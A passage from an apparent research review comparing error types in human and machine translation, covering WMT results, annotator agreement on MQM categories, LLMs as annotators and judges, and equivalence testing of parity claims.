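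The annotators marked 561,481 errors using Error Span Annotation (ESA), which grades errors by severity but doesn't categorize them. About a quarter of the errors in the from-scratch human translations were major (0.30 of 1.22 per segment), compared with 44% in the post-edited translations (0.36 of 0.81) and 49% across all entries. The 49% includes weak systems and languages that machines handle badly, so it exaggerates the difference between people and the best models.

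Some of the marks have no length, probably because the annotator was showing where something was missing. These make up 7.9% of the marks on human translations written from scratch, 19.7% on post-edited ones and 12.7% overall. If they do stand for omissions, the translators working from scratch were not especially prone to leaving things out, unlike the translators from Chinese in the NMT-era studies.

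In 2025 the human translations had done worse. Kocmi and colleagues, who organise the evaluation, reported that they were in the winning group, which is roughly the entries statistically level with the best, in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and came first or joint first among the machines in 14 of 16 pairs. The results varied widely by language:

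| 2025 language pair | Human translation (0–100) | Best machine | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |

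Some of this variation must come from the translators, because different sponsors paid for the translations and used different agencies. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that WMT's human translations do not necessarily get the same checks as sworn or published translations.

Annotators sorted errors into MQM categories for only two of the 2025 language pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, and the human translation had the best score in both. Into Korean, the human translation had 1.9 error points per segment and the best machine had 2.5, but the difference was not significant. From Japanese into Chinese, the human translation had 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4.4, a significant difference. These segments were often 100 words or longer, so the points are not comparable with those from earlier years. The totals don't show which categories gave the translators their advantage.

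According to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024), the human translations were in the winning group for seven of 11 language pairs, although some systems were close to flawless from English into Spanish. The drop to six of 15 the following year is not a clean measure of progress in machine translation, because WMT changed the language pairs and deliberately picked harder texts.

Kim and colleagues found that human translations did not rank first in any of the three language pairs in the separate MQM annotations from 2024. The two human translations into German ranked sixth and ninth of 19 entries. The one into Spanish ranked eighth of 15, with 0.55 error points per segment against 0.12 for GPT-4. The human translation from Japanese into Chinese ranked second, with 1.38 points against 1.25 for Claude 3.5.

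Their analysis also gives rates for a few types of error in the human translations from 2022 to 2024:

| Type of error in human translations | Per 1,000 segments | Share of all errors | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, punctuation and similar slips | 142.9 | 14.5% | 1.1% |
| Wrong names | 24.1 | 7.4% | 44.0% |
| Added content | 21.7 | 3.2% | 51.5% |
| Words left in the source language | 20.2 | 2.0% | 25.3% |

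The rates and shares of all errors are medians across language pairs, and those for names come from only three pairs. Annotators judged half of the human additions to be major errors, which counts against the suggestion from the NMT period that many of them are harmless clarifications.

### GPT-4 against junior and senior translators

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with junior, mid-level and senior translators in *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators*. A junior translator might be a graduate student with a year or two in the industry. Mid-level translators had three to five years' experience or were native speakers of the target language. Senior translators had at least ten years' experience, a professional certificate and a score of 99% on the company's quarterly tests. All worked for the Lan-Bridge Group, a translation company that also employs two of the researchers.

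The test had 1,600 sentences, with 200 for each direction between English and Chinese, English and Russian, and Chinese and Hindi, plus 200 each about technology and biomedicine from Chinese into English. Yan and colleagues prohibited the translators from using machine translation after noticing that many relied on it heavily. The comparison also included SeamlessM4T, an NMT system. Two experts marked errors in all versions of each sentence using 13 MQM categories, without knowing who or what had produced each version, and two more reviewed the marks.

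Each error's score depended on how much of the translation it covered, so a long error counted for more than a short one.

| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors | Accuracy | Fluency | Accuracy share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T (NMT) | 29.5 | 17.4 | 28.3 | 17.4 | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 46% |
| Junior | 18.2 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 40% |
| Mid-level | 20.2 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 54% |
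| Senior | 12.0 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 57% |

GPT-4's error total was close to those of the junior and mid-level translators, but it made twice as many major errors as the senior ones. Its error mix (last column, calculated from the accuracy and fluency scores) fell between those of the junior and senior translators, which were 17 percentage points apart.

About two-thirds of the gap between SeamlessM4T, the NMT system, and the senior translators was in accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that NMT systems lost most of their points for mistranslation. For GPT-4, about two-thirds of the gap was in fluency. This is partly because Yan and colleagues count unnatural wording as a fluency error, whereas the 2021 version of MQM puts it under style. Under either scheme, GPT-4's main disadvantage was how its sentences read.

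Yan and colleagues write that a major error counts as three minor ones in the accuracy and fluency scores. But for every translator, those two scores add up to nearly the same total as the minor and major errors, so the category scores seem to treat all errors alike. Scoring errors by length may also mean that omissions are barely counted, because an omission leaves little or no text to mark. Since omission was a common human error in several earlier studies, this could make the human translators look better than they were.

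The comparison differs by language pair. Each cell below gives the accuracy score, then the fluency score, and lower is better. These scores are on a larger scale than the overall scores, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Translator | English–Russian | English–Chinese | Chinese–Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T (NMT) | 14.8 / 14.6 | 129.2 / 55.5 | 202.9 / 17.6 |
| GPT-4 | 15.8 / 14.1 | 29.6 / 35.0 | 44.4 / 22.8 |
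| Junior | 8.5 / 17.1 | 36.0 / 34.2 | None |
| Mid-level | 15.1 / 14.8 | 37.6 / 23.0 | 59.0 / 22.8 |
| Senior | 15.8 / 14.2 | 12.4 / 7.6 | 45.4 / 15.2 |

Senior translators made far fewer errors than GPT-4 only between English and Chinese, where GPT-4 made about three times as many. Between English and Russian, their totals were almost the same, and the junior translator had the lowest total, which is odd if the levels measure skill. In discussing the biomedical texts, Yan and colleagues write about "the senior translator" and "our medium translator", so each level may have been a single person, at least for that task. The results would then depend heavily on whom the company assigned.

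GPT-4 also did worse than the junior translator when translating from Chinese into English, in all three subjects. Its combined accuracy and fluency score, where higher is worse, was higher by 42% on news, 21% on technology and 47% on biomedicine. The finding that GPT-4 is as good as a junior translator is an average that includes these losses.

The age of the model matters for all of these results. Yan and colleagues used gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI released in November 2023. In WMT's evaluation that year, GPT-4 was the best machine from English into German and from Hebrew into English, but the human translation still had a lower error score in both (3.09 against 3.81, and 1.18 against 1.33). The best systems of 2025 overtook the human translations in most language pairs, and the 2026 entries included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4's weaknesses in grammar and names may be much smaller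 in newer models, so the study is a better guide to which kinds of error to look for than to how often current models make them.

### Literal translation

Mistranslation was the most frequent error for every translator in the study, human or machine. GPT-4 made about as many mistranslations as the junior and mid-level translators. It did worse than people on names and grammar, and also on register when translating between English and Chinese.

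Yan and colleagues trace many of GPT-4's errors to translating word by word. GPT-4 translated "the Safer Transport Command", a police unit, into Chinese as a command centre for safer traffic. A human translator who did not know the unit could have looked it up, but GPT-4 had no web access in this test. GPT-4 also kept the English structure when translating a user's complaint of "just a white screen", while the human translator wrote that the page was blank, as a Chinese speaker would.

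Junior translators produced about as much "unnatural flow" (text that is too literal or sounds odd) as GPT-4 and SeamlessM4T did. Mid-level and senior translators produced much less.

In one of the paper's examples, a person translated more literally than GPT-4. A Chinese car review praises a dashboard's design with an idiom whose characters literally mean that something can be circled and dotted. GPT-4 called the design "noteworthy". The human translator wrote that the dashboard "is designed to be circular" and that "the seat is wrapped in place, the material is careful". The translator also translated imitation leather as leather. Phrases like these could come from an inexperienced translator, or from an older machine translation tool that the translator used despite the ban.

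Yan and colleagues illustrate a fault in GPT-4 with a sentence that describes seats as "well-contoured, made with quality materials, and offer a comfortable ride", three phrases that don't match grammatically. They call this a problem of consistent usage, and in their abstract they list "lexical inconsistency" as one of GPT-4's two main limitations. In their conclusion, however, they say GPT-4 uses words more consistently than people do. Their examples are mismatched phrases and shifts of tense or pronoun, which are better evidence of inconsistent grammar than of inconsistent vocabulary.

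LLM judges may also favour literal translation. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, an LLM judge gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and from-scratch human translations a mid-table 13.3. The judge's developers suggested that it might rank polished work above first drafts, or that it might tolerate text that stays close to the structure of the source and penalise freer choices. The second explanation seems more likely, because human annotators ranked the from-scratch translations first, so these were probably not rough drafts. However, the ranks cover different sets of language pairs, so this evidence is only indirect.

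### Invented content

Human translators made up more content than GPT-4 did. Yan and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to produce many hallucinations, or content with no basis in the source, but found almost none in any translation direction. Addition was among the five most common errors even for senior translators, while neither addition nor omission was among GPT-4's top five.

In a sports discussion, someone wrote that a player had health concerns, "but we also have Daley entering his 2nd year". The human translator wrote in Chinese that Daley was two years old. GPT-4 translated the phrase literally as "entering his second year", which is right whether or not the model understood that Daley was an athlete in a second season. Yan and colleagues conclude that people tend to imagine missing details when a sentence gives them too little information. Unlike in most professional work, the translators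 seem to have had only separate sentences to work from, and they would probably have made fewer such errors if they had seen the whole discussion.

The label "mistranslation" seems to cover different kinds of error in human and machine translation. The scheme's category for invented content, "MT Hallucination", covers text unrelated to the source, gibberish and repetition. A sensible sentence about a toddler, written by a person who misread a phrase, does not fit that description, so it would presumably count as a mistranslation. GPT-4's "traffic command centre" also mistranslates a phrase, but by following the source wording too closely rather than straying too far from it. A reviewer would need to check different things to catch each error, because the literal one tends to sound slightly off, while the invented one can read well.

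The "mistranslation" category can also mislead for WMT's spoken texts, but for a different reason. Systems receive a video and an automatic transcript that contains errors, and annotators compare the translation with the video. If a system relies on the transcript and accurately translates a misheard word, annotators will mark a mistranslation even though the error came from the transcript. For the Czech videos in 2025, the human translators first corrected the transcript against the video.

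This may account for much of the human advantage on speech. In the 2026 data, both the from-scratch and the post-edited human translations averaged 83.4 on spoken segments, no worse than on other texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents that came with video or screenshots and 88.6 on text alone. The documents with video or screenshots included social media posts as well as speech, and some may have been harder to translate. Still, given its score on text alone, the model probably lost many of its points on those documents for reasons other than its command of the two languages.

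### Failures that people hardly ever make

Some LLM failures have no real human equivalent. When Kanojia and colleagues used automatic quality scores to choose the best of many machine translations, language-identification software flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the software confused Indonesian with Malay. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and 50 documents that should have been in Belarusian were in Ukrainian. These fluent translations had received higher automatic scores than correct ones.

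Translating into the wrong language is a problem mainly for weaker models and languages with little training data. After Kanojia and colleagues added a penalty for output in the wrong language, their system chose GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for nearly all the Armenian documents and most of the Kazakh ones. A professional translator might leave a word untranslated, as the human references show, but would not translate a whole document into Russian instead of Kazakh.

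Evaluators do not always see such failures. When Kocmi and colleagues collected translations from LLMs in 2025, they first asked for each whole document at once. If a model failed to preserve the paragraph breaks, they had it translate the document one paragraph at a time. GPT-4.1 succeeded with whole documents 97% of the time, Claude 4 68% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 27%. The annotators then judged the repaired translations, so the error data do not include the missing or merged paragraphs that someone using the model directly would have noticed.

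WMT has since widened its definition of an error to include some of these problems. In 2026 each text came with instructions, such as to use a formal voice, follow a glossary or preserve a file's format, and failing to follow them counted as a translation error. Researchers also submitted a test set for models that refuse to translate, according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

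### Literary translation

Literary texts received the highest scores in WMT's 2025 evaluation, which surprised the organisers. Human annotators gave the top-scoring translation of the English literary text 98.6 out of 100 in Serbian, 98.4 in Japanese and 98.3 in Chinese. The top-scoring translations of speech received 89.5, 86.3 and 83.7 in the same languages.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high scores. They selected the hardest texts for news, speech and social media, but had too few stories to do the same. Annotators who mark errors may also give high scores to translations that are technically correct but lose the author's voice or are less enjoyable to read. With scores this near the maximum, the method can hardly distinguish a translation that is merely free of errors from one that a reader would prefer.

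The test was also narrow. The English text was the first two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, about 9,900 words, and the Japanese texts were two short stories from 1938 and 1942. Strong results on these texts do not show that a model can translate a literary novel as well as an experienced literary translator.

Tan and colleagues show that LLMs can also improve fluency without improving accuracy when they revise their own literary translations. For this part of the study, an LLM judge scored accuracy, fluency and style separately. Four rounds of revision raised DeepSeek-V3's overall score by 3.6 points out of 100. Its fluency score rose by 2.6, but its accuracy score fell by 0.2. Even when told to concentrate on accuracy, the model raised that score by only 1.0. Human evaluators showed the same pattern when they compared drafts with revisions. For fluency, 98% preferred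 the revision, but their preferences on accuracy were much more mixed.

Tan and colleagues contrast the models' revisions with human post-editing, which people usually describe as finding errors and changing as little as possible. The models typically rewrote 25–40% of the words when they revised one segment at a time, and they did not focus on the passages where their uncertainty was highest. The researchers did not test human editors, so the comparison relies on that general description.

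Human editing can also make a translation less accurate. In the 150-sentence count of Chinese news, the translation that a native English speaker had checked read well but left out far more content than the others. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked DeepSeek-V3 to polish its draft without seeing the source. Its fluency score rose by 2.0 points and its accuracy score fell by 3.8, although they had told it not to change the meaning. If the native speaker was also working mainly from the English, as seems likely, the person and the model lost accuracy for the same reason, and the label "accuracy error" would cover the same failure in both.

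## Do annotators agree on which category an error belongs to?

Professional annotators often disagree about where the errors in a translation are and which categories they belong to. In the best recent data, two annotators agree on the location of only about half the errors. They agree most on mistranslations and omissions, and hardly at all on some rarer categories such as register. A difference between the kinds of errors found in human and machine translations may therefore come partly from who marked the errors, as the two conflicting counts for Microsoft's 2018 system suggest.

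### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two annotators agree can mislead, because annotators who rarely find an error will agree on nearly every sentence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that annotators A and B check the same 100 sentences for omissions:

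| | B finds an omission | B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds an omission | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A finds none | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 sentences. If each had placed the same number of marks at random, both would have marked an omission in 3% of sentences (20% × 15%) and neither would have in 68% (80% × 85%). Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or 0.48.

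Kappa can be low for a rare error even when annotators agree on most sentences. If two annotators each find an untranslated word in two of 100 sentences, with no sentence in common, they agree on the other 96 and kappa is −0.02.

Kappa also needs fixed units, such as sentences, whereas annotators who highlight errors decide for themselves where each one starts and ends. For highlighted errors, researchers more often use span F1:

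F1 = 2 × matching marks ÷ (A's marks + B's marks)

If annotator A marks four errors, annotator B marks six, and three of them match, F1 is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. Researchers may count any overlap as a match or require the same category as well. F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so an F1 of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.5 do not mean the same thing.

### Agreement by category

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, published in October 2026, researchers at Apple calculated F1 between annotators for more than twenty categories. They used WMT's 2023 annotations, which cover English to German and Chinese to English, and their own collection of translated web pages in 70 language pairs. Two or three annotators had marked each text. In the table's top row, two marked errors match if they share at least one character. In the other rows, they must also have the same label.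 The categories run from most to least common in the WMT data.

| F1 | Two people, WMT data | Two people, web pages | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person, WMT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Unsuitable terminology | 0.07 | Not used | 0.05 |
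| Omission | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistency | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Garbled segments | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Date format | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Name format | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Annotators mostly disagree about whether there is an error at all, but they also sometimes label the same error differently. The table gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In the WMT data, agreement on location alone is 0.51. No category scores above 0.37, so agreement on location and label together cannot be much higher than that. Annotators must therefore have chosen different labels for at least a quarter of the errors they both found. On the web pages, the same reasoning gives at least a fifth.

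Mistranslation, omission and addition are the safest categories to compare. Mistranslation's agreement score is partly due to its breadth, since a broad label is easier to agree on. Omissions and additions are much rarer, so their scores are more impressive, and people did worse than machines in these two categories in several of the older studies. Grammar and awkward style are safe to compare only when the differences are large. Terminology, register, inconsistency and name format are not safe to compare on these figures. A possible exception is the earlier finding that machines lost twice as many points as people for name formats in Chinese news, because such errors were common in those texts and the annotators may have had a clearer idea of what to look for.

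Even unreliable labels can support a comparison if the mistakes are random. Suppose mistranslations make up 60% of a machine's errors and 40% of a person's, and annotators misjudge whether an error is a mistranslation one time in five. The measured shares would then be 56% and 44%. Random mislabelling makes two error mixes look more alike than they are, so it hides real differences more often than it creates false ones. Systematic mislabelling is worse because it can create a difference where none exists.

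Klubička and colleagues found a similar order of categories by agreement in their English-to-Croatian study, where they calculated kappa on whether a sentence contained each type of error. The table shows their figures for the neural system and for all three systems together.

| Kappa | Neural system | All three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all types | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mistranslation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
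| Omission | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Addition | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Untranslated text | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Fluency, all types | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Grammar, all types | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Word order | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Agreement (gender, number, case, person) | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Register | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Spelling | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whether there is any error | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Their two annotators had the same degree and native language, and sometimes discussed difficult sentences, so these figures are probably higher than two strangers would achieve. Lommel and colleagues had earlier reported kappas of only 0.25 to 0.34, but they compared annotations word by word, which is a harder test because annotators can recognise the same problem and highlight different words. For example, both Croatian annotators saw a word-order error in a garbled sentence about the television presenter Trakhtenberg, but disagreed about which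 words were out of place.

Agreement also fell as the translations got better. Kappa for whether a sentence had any error was 0.80 for the weakest system, 0.67 for the middle one and 0.51 for the neural one. Klubička and colleagues suggest that the errors of a more fluent system are more open to interpretation. Kappa's sensitivity to rare errors may explain some of the fall, but if their explanation is right, labels will be least reliable for the strongest machines and the best human translators, which are the ones compared to judge whether machines have reached human parity.

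### Strict and lenient annotators

Freitag and colleagues published the average penalties that each of their six professional translators gave in the 2020 data. The table shows each annotator's Chinese-to-English penalties as a multiple of the group average. The last column, calculated from the same data, shows what share of the annotator's total penalty was for fluency errors.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Fluency | Everything else | Fluency share of points |
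|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.94 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 9% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 9% |
| 6 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 9% |

Annotator 3 gave average penalties for accuracy errors but penalized fluency errors 3.4 times as heavily as annotator 4. In this language pair, machine translations lost only 1.1 times as many fluency points as human ones. If annotator 3 had marked only the human translations and annotator 4 only the machine ones, the machine translations would have looked far more fluent.

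For English-to-German translation, annotators 2 and 6 gave almost the same total, 1.79 and 1.76 points per segment. But accuracy errors made up 46% of annotator 2's points and 69% of annotator 6's. According to Freitag and colleagues, annotator 2 often used the label for awkward style, while annotator 6 barely used it. The accuracy share differed by only seven percentage points between human and machine translations in that language pair, compared with 23 between these two annotators. Some of the gap between the annotators may come from the texts, since each marked about half the documents.

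### Professionals and non-experts

To test whether expertise matters, Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank three English versions of 299 Chinese news sentences. The versions were the professional translation H_A, Microsoft's output and Google's. Kappa was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.13 for the researchers. Agreement was low even between the professionals, and since there were only two of them, another pair could have scored quite differently.

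The professionals also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than the researchers did. On a scale calculated from the rankings, the human translation scored 1.05 points above Microsoft's system among the professionals and 0.38 points above it among the researchers. Only the professionals' gap was statistically significant.

Freitag and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when crowd workers and professional translators scored the 2020 translations from 0 to 6. From English into German, the best human translation scored 0.20 points higher than the best machine translation with crowd workers and 1.21 points higher with professionals. From Chinese into English, crowd workers gave their highest score to a machine translation.

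These are rankings and overall scores, so they do not show directly that professionals label errors more consistently. But they suggest that non-experts overlook many errors, and annotators can't label errors they don't notice.

### Making the labels more reliable

The most useful precaution is to have the same annotator mark every version of a text. Someone who penalizes bad grammar twice as heavily as a colleague will do so in both the human and the machine translation, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Klubička and colleagues' annotators counted different numbers of errors, but one found 44% fewer in the neural output than in the weakest system's, and the other found 50% fewer. Using the same annotator throughout doesn't help when annotators draw the line between two categories differently. If machines write more stilted sentences than people, an annotator who calls these mistranslations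 and one who calls them awkward will still disagree about what machines do wrong.

Hiding where each translation came from stops annotators from looking harder for faults in the machine's version, or expecting a particular kind of fault. Using several annotators, as Freitag and colleagues did, evens out individual habits. By resampling their data, they estimated that a reliable ranking needs 951 ratings per system from English into German and 3,720 from Chinese into English. Those figures are for total scores, and comparing systems on a single uncommon category would take many more.

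Annotators can also see several translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators marking ten English-to-Japanese translations, one of them human. When annotators saw three translations at once instead of one, the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points out of 100 to 17, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54. A translation's position on the screen barely affected its score, but a strong neighbour slightly lowered it.

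The side-by-side view may also have helped the human translation, which came fifth when annotators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three at a time. Its gap behind Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9. The test had only 97 segments, so the change could be chance. WMT (2026) chose the side-by-side method for its human evaluation that year, but annotators using it do not label error categories.

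Another approach is to let annotators correct one another. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a second annotator revised an earlier annotator's marks, and the results agreed better with those of a separate group. The researchers planted false errors to check that annotators weren't just accepting the earlier marks. Most annotators usually removed or changed them, but one kept 78.8%. For *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), at least two experts marked each of 60 machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, then met to settle every difference. The final labels therefore have 100% agreement by design and do not show how much the experts disagreed at first.

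Merging categories removes disagreements about fine distinctions. Tan and colleagues, for example, reported style and terminology together. But merging can also hide the finding, as it does in the 2020 Chinese-to-English data when omissions and additions are counted with mistranslations. Merging style with terminology loses less information, since annotators can hardly agree on terminology anyway.

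### Language models as annotators

LLMs can mark errors far more cheaply than people, but they tend to mark more. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) compared three models with WMT's human annotators on Chinese-to-English translations. The human figures differ slightly between rows because each row leaves out segments where the model's answer was unusable.

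| Model | Errors per segment: model | Errors per segment: people | Major errors per minor error: model | Major errors per minor error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.79 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 3.29 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA 3 | 2.58 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Most of the extra errors were real. For example, GPT-4o marked a major error in "The battery is working" because the Chinese means that the battery is in use, and Wang and colleagues agreed. They then asked GPT-4o to grade each error's severity from 1 to 5 and discarded those below 3, which reduced its count to about 1.4 errors per segment. The error rate from an LLM annotator therefore depends heavily on the severity threshold that researchers choose.

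Even after Wang and colleagues reduced the labels to a few broad categories, GPT-4o's F1 against human labels was only 0.51 for accuracy, 0.29 for fluency and 0.24 for style. It marked no omissions until the prompt included an example of one. In the Apple study, the four LLMs scored between 0.06 and 0.30 on omissions, compared with 0.36 for two people. None of them agreed with people at all on untranslated text in the WMT data.

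Newer models probably do better. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on test questions that DeepL had machine-translated into nine languages. GPT-5.2 agreed with a professional annotator on where the errors were with an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, but each language had only 25 segments and one annotator.

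Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the English source. One question said "terrestrial plants" where it meant "planets", and the German translation kept "plants". Both people and LLMs sometimes marked such cases, though it's debatable whether they are translation errors.

LLMs can also help researchers find unreliable human annotations. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the Apple researchers found that their two rounds of human annotation agreed at about chance level or worse, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than the other. That suggests a problem with the other round. The researchers point out that even if an LLM agrees with people more than people agree with each other, this does not by itself show that the LLM is the better annotator, because the human labels used for comparison are so unreliable.

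### Could LLM annotators favour machine translations?

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites research showing that LLM judges may penalize creative literary solutions and tend to favor their own output. Automatic quality measures also favor literal translations of idioms. Since professional translators depart from the source's wording more often than machines do, a judge with these biases would find extra "errors" in human work, probably under mistranslation or addition, two of the categories that people label most consistently.

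LLMs can also miss failures that are typical of machines. In WMT's 2025 data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators gave these zero, as instructed. The LLMs in the Apple study had the same instruction but gave them high scores because the meaning was right.

Some annotator weaknesses favour human translators instead. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English data, human translators left out more than machines did, so GPT-4o's failure to notice omissions when given no example would have made the human translators look better than they were.

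*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a direct test of whether an LLM judge prefers machine-translated text. The judge compares a human-written text with a version machine-translated into another language and back, and sees each pair in both orders. The researchers keep only the pairs where the judge picks the same text both times, then calculate how often it picked the machine-translated one. If the judge was consistent on 80 of 100 pairs and picked the machine-translated text in 48 of those, the score would be 0.6. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference.

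To use the same idea for translation errors, researchers would need human translations made without machine help. They would also need professional annotators to mark the same texts, because a judge that prefers the machine's version may be right that it is better.

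## What can error counts by category show about parity?

Error counts can show that a machine made more mistakes of some kind than a particular translator did on particular texts. They seldom show that the machine's error rate was no higher, because most published counts are too small to distinguish equal rates from moderately different ones. Even with a large count, the result depends on how heavily serious errors are weighted, which human translation the researchers chose, and which language the source text was originally written in.

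### "No significant difference" is not equality

Microsoft's researchers claimed parity in 2018 because they found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) got the same kind of result from error counts and explained why it did not show whether machine translation had reached parity.

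The researchers worked in the language department of a multinational insurance company. They trained NMT systems on the company's own texts and terminology to translate from German into English, French and Italian. Outside translators whom the company regularly hired translated the same documents as the systems, from scratch. The researchers then made a version of each document in which about half the segments came from the translator and half from the machine, in random order.

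Ten of the company's in-house translators corrected these documents and flagged every segment that had a wrong term, an omission or a typographical error. Fischer and Läubli had told them that the whole text was machine translation, so that they would concentrate on the segments instead of guessing who wrote them. The translators seem to have believed this, as one complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had written.

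| Target language | Segments checked (human / machine) | Wrong terms | Omissions | Typography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 150 / 150 | 8 / 15 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 4 |
| French | 237 / 238 | 27 / 39 | 14 / 12 | 5 / 3 |
| Italian | 244 / 248 | 18 / 19 | 4 / 1 | 8 / 6 |

None of the nine differences is significant, which would count as parity under the 2018 definition. Fischer and Läubli pointed out that either the rates are equal or the sample was too small to show the difference. Their example was omissions in English, which were five times as common in the machine's segments, although a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The counts are compatible with a machine rate from about one percentage point below the translator's to seven points above it. Fischer and Läubli wrote that a study designed to assess parity would need a larger sample.

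The in-house translators' corrections also suggest a gap that the three categories did not show. In English, they changed 25% of the machine's segments and 13% of the human ones. In French, they changed 38% and 28%. Both differences are significant. In Italian, they changed fewer of the machine's segments (20% against 27%), but that difference could be chance.

A tie can also hide raters who lean in opposite directions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-evaluated an English-to-German system that had outscored the human translation at WMT 2019. Professional translators preferred the human version 36.9% of the time and the machine's 34.9%. The difference was nowhere near significant, so the study concluded that the system had reached parity. But one of the two translators leaned towards the human version (54.7%, excluding ties)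 and the other slightly towards the machine's (51.5%). Raters who were not translators preferred the machine's version by 42.3% to 36.7% (p = 0.06). That result also counts as parity, though it is close to being significant evidence that they preferred the machine's version.

### Testing for equality

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equality. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the data contradict it. They usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin on either side of zero. A small or noisy study produces a wide interval and fails this test, but it would probably pass under the 2018 definition.

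Kim and colleagues used this method in their experiment with deliberately inconsistent documents. They set a margin of half an error per segment, about a fifth of the usual number. Annotators marked 0.15 more errors per segment in the inconsistent documents than in the coherent ones, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25. The interval excludes zero, so the difference would be significant in an ordinary test. It also lies well inside the margin, so the documents are equivalent under the equivalence test. The difference is probably real but too small to matter by the margin they set.

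Fischer and Läubli's counts allow a rough equivalence test, which they did not run themselves. The table below adds up the counts for the three languages and uses a margin of two percentage points.

| Segments with an error | Human | Machine | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong terms | 8.4% | 11.5% | +3.1 | +0.3 to +5.8 | No |
| Omissions | 3.0% | 2.8% | −0.2 | −1.7 to +1.4 | Yes |
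| Typography | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 | −1.9 to +0.9 | Yes |

There is some evidence that the machine and the human translator made about the same number of omissions and typography errors, but the machine probably made more terminology errors. The original tests found "no significant difference" in any of these three categories. The calculation behind these comparisons ignores differences between raters. It also averages over languages where the results may differ, since the machine omitted more than the translator in English but less in Italian.

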